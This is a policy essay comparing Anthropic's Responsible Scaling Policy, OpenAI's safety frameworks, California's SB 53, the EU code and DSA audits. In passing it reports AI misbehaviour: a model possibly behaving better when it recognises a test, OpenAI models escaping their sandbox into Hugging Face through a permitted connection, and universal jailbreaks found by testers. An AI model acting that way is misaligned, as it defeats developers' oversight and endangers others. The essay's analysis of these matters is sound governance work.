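Anthropic's ISO certificates concern its general management of security and AI. Its specific rules on catastrophic risk are in a document it wrote itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. (Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 for its obligations under laws such as California's.)

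The policy has a longer public record than any other safety framework. By July 2026 it had gone through nine versions, five of them that year. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, often with the changes marked, so outsiders can see what the company promised at each date. It has also admitted several lapses and let an outside organisation publish criticism of its risk assessments.

### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

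Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's original design as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make a biological weapon, the company must have a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard covers misuse by customers and relies heavily on classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any classifiers.

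Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, though it wasn't sure that its models had passed the threshold for them. The models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

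The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

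In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold does not count as crossed if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. So if progress would have halved without AI tools but continues at its usual pace with them, the company need not act. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 if a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The policy also requires a public Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments.

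Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

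### Four commitments before and after revision

| Commitment | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between full evaluations | Three months (2023) | Six months (October 2024) |
| Insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (March 2025) | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (May 2025) |
| Automated AI research | A written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher (March 2025) | No such case required, and a single, higher threshold (February 2026) |
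| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards (2023 to 2025) | Delays promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards (February 2026) |

The second change took effect on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month, so the earlier, stricter wording never applied to a model in use. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that the danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, but this is less convincing because one employee who published them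 would give everyone an unguarded model.

Anthropic has also withdrawn its promise of stronger security for more capable models. The old policy set an ASL-4 standard for them, which would protect the weights against theft by governments and was roughly equal to Security Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this standard now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

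The timing of the third change also looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) abolished the threshold. But Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report with the 10 February announcement.

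The pause commitment attracted the most attention. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that both versions had an exception. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

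Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment, and version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. In November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models while safety and security measures caught up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the pause voluntary, along with other steps such as a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. This is some evidence that Anthropic remained willing to pause after dropping the commitment. But if it had kept releasing models, an auditor would probably have had no rule to hold it to.

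### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic released the second version of its policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the change arguably required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have understated the model's abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required for a sixfold increase in scale.

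Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It began to track gaps like the missing techniques, and it changed or clarified the policy in the other three cases. For instance, it extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That reason is sensible, but doubling the interval is a large change for a three-day delay. Anthropic also concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies.

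Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse in August 2026. Its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on traffic from contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This may not have broken the letter of the policy. Since 2024 the deployment standard had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the usual safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, and Anthropic could argue that contractors fell into one of those categories.

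Even so, the public description of the safeguards was incomplete. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the classifiers were still off for contractors, listed "real-time classifier guards" among the current protections and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". A reviewer comparing the report with the policy would have found them consistent, but a single prohibited test request from a contractor's account at almost any time in those eleven months would have shown that the classifiers were off.

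Employees may notice such things before a reviewer does. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports. AIWI, a whistleblowing group, says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. AIWI had no details of what the company measures or how anyone reviews the system.

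### Who has checked

Under the policy, Anthropic is to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review or named a firm that carried one out. The policy does not require publication, so a review may have taken place in private. The list of lapses from 2024 came from Anthropic's examination of its own compliance.

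More is known about outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. These are closer to adequacy reviews because the reviewer judges whether the company's reasoning supports its conclusion. METR, which also looked into the 2026 test incidents, has published three. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) removed some passages from the public version of its report, but showed them to METR and asked whether the removals were appropriate. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

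METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, again with access to an unredacted version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR worried most that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

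The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), was the most critical. It found the evidence in that section of the February report inadequate. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR pointed out that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

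Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But it noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

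METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. Within about two months, a careful outside reader with access to internal material had found a miscounted answer and a badly designed question, which is a good argument for such reviews.

Anthropic could veto publication of the May review, but it did not do so or remove any text. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. METR did not examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, which described the classifiers that were off for contractors.

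None of these reviews was compulsory. The policy requires one only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the company redacts its report so heavily that outsiders can't properly judge the conclusions. The rules on who may do a required review are stricter in some ways than those for ISO certifiers. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on such companies for its income, and the trust must approve the reviewer. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the research threshold, a heavily redacted report would now need an outside review.

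Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report, and recommended that it do so next time. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", but a review by the company's own model is no substitute for an independent one. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working by November with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's.

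Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of becoming as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing a new automated system with the bounties it had run since April. That comparison tests how well a safeguard works, and few ISO-certified companies publish anything like it, but Anthropic ran it and judged the result itself.

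### What an ISO-certified company cannot change

A company with an ISO 27001 certificate has much of the same freedom. If it keeps missing a 48-hour deadline for installing patches, it can extend the deadline to a week, and the next auditor will check against the new deadline. Anthropic made the same kind of change when it moved from three months to six.

A company certified under ISO 27001 cannot change the standard, and ISO and the IEC have issued only three editions of it since 2005. Anthropic writes its own Responsible Scaling Policy, including the thresholds, the safeguards, the rules for outside review and the procedure for changing them. It was therefore able to remove its pause commitment while remaining in full compliance with the policy.

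However, Anthropic is more open about its revisions than most certified companies. It publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, with a list of the changes and often its reasons for them. When a certified company relaxes an internal deadline, its customers usually don't hear about it.

### Lowered standards or corrected rules

Critics say Anthropic lowers its standards when they become hard to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, although the policy had always allowed revisions. A commenter on his post reported that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely regard the rewrite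 as a broken commitment, and that some no longer give any weight to AI companies' promises.

Williams and Freund's best argument is that a safety commitment is useful to outsiders mainly when keeping it would hurt the company. If the company can revise the commitment at that point, nobody can rely on it beforehand. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments and competitors to act. Declaring the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while carrying on would not have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them too, without adopting its new reports.

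Anthropic's main reply is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic also argues that one company could not meet some of the old requirements alone. According to RAND, security against the most capable governments' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the higher safety levels and defined them so that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

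Another argument for the rewrite is that Anthropic may find it easier to be honest about a dangerous capability when less depends on the test result. When crossing a threshold triggers a halt or very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason to conclude that no model has crossed it. The staff survey, which Anthropic ran under the old rules, gives this some support. Anthropic told employees at the start of the questionnaire that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4", then asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might make people understate what the model could do.

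Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Their remaining concern is that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

Each reading fits some of the revisions. The longer evaluation interval, the trust's new power to request reviews and the reporting on internal models look like lessons from experience. The insider exclusion and the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold look more like adjustments to what the company could meet, since each came just as the old rule was about to matter. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and they may be sincere.

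Deleting a promise that the company would not have kept closes a gap between policy and practice. But if the deleted safeguard was necessary, the deletion creates a means-ends gap, which an annual compliance review would not detect. To tell whether a revision was a correction or a retreat, a reviewer would need the internal documents behind it, including those showing how likely the company then thought it was to meet the old rule.

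## Safety frameworks written to satisfy California law and the EU code

Anthropic could delete its pause commitment because the policy containing it was voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice accept a similar duty. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has more reason to keep it, but also more reason to word it loosely or leave it out. OpenAI offers the clearest comparison because it has published both a voluntary framework and one written for regulators. The one for regulators has firmer deadlines but omits the strictest rule in the voluntary framework.

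### What SB 53 requires

California's law, SB 53, applies in full to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime, such as a cyberattack, without human supervision, or evades human control.

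The framework must cover ten topics. It must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, applies safeguards when a model reaches them, reviews those safeguards before release, and manages the risks of using a model inside the company. It must also describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents, uses outside assessors, applies recognised standards, handles internal governance, and updates the framework.

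The law does not set the thresholds or define an adequate safeguard. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments. The developer has much the same freedom as a company choosing its own controls under ISO 27001, except that nobody has to certify the result.

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so outsiders may not learn of a relaxed rule until a month after it takes effect. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. It may black out trade secrets and security details in published documents but must keep the originals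 for five years, which would help an investigator.

Under the California law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a safeguard left off for 30 days could be one violation or 30. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

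An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030. Its sponsors dropped this to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Without audits, the Attorney General depends largely on what companies publish and on what employees report. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. (Illinois will add annual audits from 2028.)

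### The EU code

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework, follows it, and gives the regulator a report on each covered model.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the regulator, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can impose this fine for breaching the Act, not the code, but a signatory that ignores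 its own framework loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both California law and the EU code. In California the document is the framework itself, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a separate document. European officials can therefore check OpenAI against a text that its customers have not read.

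The code has also changed which subjects OpenAI writes about. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its voluntary framework tracks. Its new document has a section on harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because this is one of the four risks listed in the code. OpenAI sets out tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". Its reason is that monitoring a model after release works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand, which may be right. Still, an auditor could confirm that the framework covers manipulation and have almost nothing further to check.

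### One framework for the law and another for ambition

OpenAI's voluntary policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal compliance document, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also separates its legal and voluntary policies. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal duties, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains, in Anthropic's words, "our voluntary safety policy".

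| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Model at the highest level of hacking ability | Stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and no explicit duty to stop development |
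| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, one of them partly numerical | Part of "loss of control", with no threshold for research speed |
| Outside testing | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Review | Tracked risks reviewed "periodically" | Whole framework assessed at least every 12 months |

The second row is the most important. The two documents define the highest level of hacking ability in almost identical words, but the voluntary one calls it "Critical" and includes an instruction to "halt further development", while the legal one calls it Tier 3 and omits that instruction. OpenAI does write that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it should otherwise withhold approval, but a regulator would have trouble establishing a violation from an implied requirement.

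The legal document is often stricter on procedure, and its firmest commitments concern paperwork. It commits OpenAI to publishing material changes within 30 days and to deciding every six months whether reports on its most capable models need updating. It also makes the legal department responsible for overseeing updates and a board committee responsible for reviewing the material ones. An auditor can check all of this from dated records.

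A company has a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If it could be fined for missing any target it published, it would probably publish only easy ones. A separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher and revise its methods as it learns. But the company can then treat its most important promises as optional.

It is unclear whether the law would recognize this division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the document is called. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI's voluntary policy meets that definition, since OpenAI describes the two documents as "together" setting out its practices. OpenAI could answer that it designated the other document to comply with SB 53 and that the voluntary policy concerns much larger harms. Either way, the voluntary policy has some legal force, because the law also forbids misleading statements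 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that advertised a halt rule it did not intend to follow could violate that provision.

Other developers besides OpenAI and Anthropic have softened their strictest promises. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine AI companies twice a year, found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The new laws should not be blamed for all of this. Anthropic had already set up its separate document for California when it dropped its pause commitment, so fear of a fine doesn't obviously explain its decision.

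### Commitments that a reviewer can test

Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing vague commitments can turn into box-ticking, and they recommend if-then wording like that in Anthropic's original policy. They also observe that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. A reviewer checking such a rule would need to know about the competitors' safeguards too.

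OpenAI's legal framework uses "may" nearly thirty times. Often the word only expresses uncertainty, but in all three sentences on outside experts it gives OpenAI permission. OpenAI "may solicit" their input, this "may include" independent testers, and OpenAI "may also rely" on published research. The company could consult nobody and still comply with that section. "As appropriate" or a close variant appears seven times, including in the passage on how the company handles safety incidents.

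An if-then version might require that if a model reaches Tier 2 for cyberattacks, an outside firm will spend at least 200 hours attacking its safeguards before release. If any method defeated all the safeguards, OpenAI would have to delay the release until it had fixed the problem. A reviewer could check compliance using an invoice, a test report and a release date.

OpenAI already does much of the testing that such a rule would require. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, reports that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (single methods that defeat a safeguard on every forbidden request in a test set) and found six. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the six its testers found should not block the release, citing their nature and its other safeguards. The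 decision may have been sound, but OpenAI had not published a number or type of jailbreak that would have blocked the release, so a compliance reviewer could confirm that the tests took place but would have no public standard for judging the result.

Numbers in a safety framework help only if they measure the right thing. One of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for AI research is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A reviewer would have to decide what counts as a generation before applying that threshold. Compliance with the 30-day limit for publishing changes is easy to verify but does not make models safer.

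The security section of OpenAI's legal framework lists ISO 27001 certification, penetration tests and SOC 2 audits among the assessments that validate the company's security controls. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. The ISO 27001 certificate's public scope lists only customer products, so a reviewer could not assume that it covers those weights.

In the same section, OpenAI states that it runs models in isolation with restricted outgoing connections by default. Two months later, its models escaped through a permitted connection, an internal service that fetched software from public libraries. The statement was probably still accurate, and OpenAI would have passed a check for compliance with the framework.

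*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements, so a developer can dispute a particular score instead of the whole grade. The method is closer to an adequacy review than anything in SB 53, because it compares the frameworks with an outside benchmark. But the scores depend only on what companies have written, so a developer could raise its score by improving the wording without changing its practice, and one with good unwritten practices would score badly.

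### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken its framework under California's new law began in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the level below Critical.

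The argument is about a table in the framework. For a model with High hacking ability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, and contains no further condition. Misalignment here means that the model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging research. The next column, which explains the risk, does mention a further condition, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It describes the danger that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls would pose "in conjunction with" such autonomy.

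The Midas Project read the safeguard as compulsory for every model rated High. OpenAI replied that the safeguard applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

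The Midas Project's reading is more natural, since someone who wants to know what the framework requires will look in the column of requirements. OpenAI's reading is still defensible, because that column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for the risk described beside it. Another table in the framework is also ambiguous. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any tracked category, which would include GPT-5.3-Codex. But it lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so it too could apply only to models with that capability.

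OpenAI acknowledged that it reviewed the model's internal activity only afterward, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. If The Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI came close to admitting the violation.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal safety group. The results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning long attacks.

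OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model was capable enough. If it had used the cybersecurity standard for both, the safeguards would have applied on either reading.

This kind of ambiguity is not an obvious defence under SB 53, because the law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to comply with the framework. A court might still hesitate to penalise a company for a reasonable interpretation of an unclear sentence, and good faith could reduce the penalty. OpenAI would also have had to publish a justification if its note in the system card materially changed the framework, but perhaps not if the note only clarified it.

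The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any outcome since. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. Johnston pointed out that a developer may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

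OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. An ISO 27001 auditor would have had to take a position on the disputed sentence. Companies do persuade auditors to accept their interpretation of a criterion, as Danylak and colleagues heard, but they still need the auditor's agreement.

The same complaint would be harder to make now, because the legal framework that OpenAI published in May omits the ambiguous rule that The Midas Project accused the company of breaking. The framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards without specifying which ones a model at each tier must have.

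### The July breach and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, the argument moved up to the Critical level, which several specialists thought the models had reached (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). If they had, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after completing its review.

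A model meets the Critical definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Johnston thought the models had met the definition on a plain reading, but he conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Severity does not matter under the second criterion. The dispute there would be over whether the strategy was new and Hugging Face was well defended, and the framework defines neither term.

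This was already an if-then commitment of the sort Homewood and colleagues recommend. It did not settle the dispute because deciding whether the "if" had been met took judgement. OpenAI reserves that judgement for its internal safety group, which weighs all the evidence, and its leaders, who make the final decision. A reviewer could check that the group had met and received the right reports, but could not tell from the text whether it had reached the right answer.

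The commitment to halt is also weaker than it first appears, because read literally it lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could do by writing them down. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the halt is probably meant to last until those safeguards are in place. But a company in a hurry could use the literal wording to justify resuming earlier.

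It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the state. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat its controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report, partly because the law excludes safety evaluations, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out this deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The state would still have had to show that exploiting a software flaw amounted to deceiving the developer.

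On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. The company slowed down at some expense, but it was revising its rule just as the rule was about to apply.

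That same week OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require tighter security and monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford to comply. A legal duty would bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI could not remove it by publishing a new version, as it could a promise in its own framework.

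## Audits of online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

California's legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, but the European Union already requires them for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), companies such as Meta, TikTok and X must assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce those risks, and hire an outside firm to audit them every year. These audits are in some ways a closer precedent for AI than ISO 27001 certification, because they are compulsory, they apply to only about two dozen services, and the auditors check the companies' own risk assessments. The reports are public, so outsiders can compare them with what the regulator later found.

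The yearly audit applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine.

### What Article 37 requires

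Article 37 of the Act requires the auditor to check whether the platform has met every duty that applies to it and kept any promises it has made under official codes of conduct. Some duties are simple, such as naming a contact point for the authorities. The broadest are in Articles 34 and 35, on "systemic" risks. A platform must assess whether its design or use could spread illegal content, distort elections, harm children or threaten fundamental rights, and take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. An auditor checking compliance with these two articles has to review another organisation's risk assessment, much as a reviewer of an AI developer's safety framework would.

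The Commission set detailed rules for these audits in a regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that they have not missed an error or omission. For each duty, they then conclude "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but they suggest improvements or have remarks on its benchmarks, or "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

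The platform must give the auditor all relevant data. Holistic AI, one of the auditing firms, notes that this includes information on who makes decisions, which IT systems are involved and how the relevant algorithms work. But FTI Consulting, which carried out the first audit of X, wrote in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that it collected less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially or legally privileged.

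As with ISO 27001, the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The fee may not depend on the result, and a firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

The platform must publish the report within three months of the audit, according to a summary by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to adopt a plan for carrying out the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures, according to the text of the Act reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

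### The results of the first two rounds

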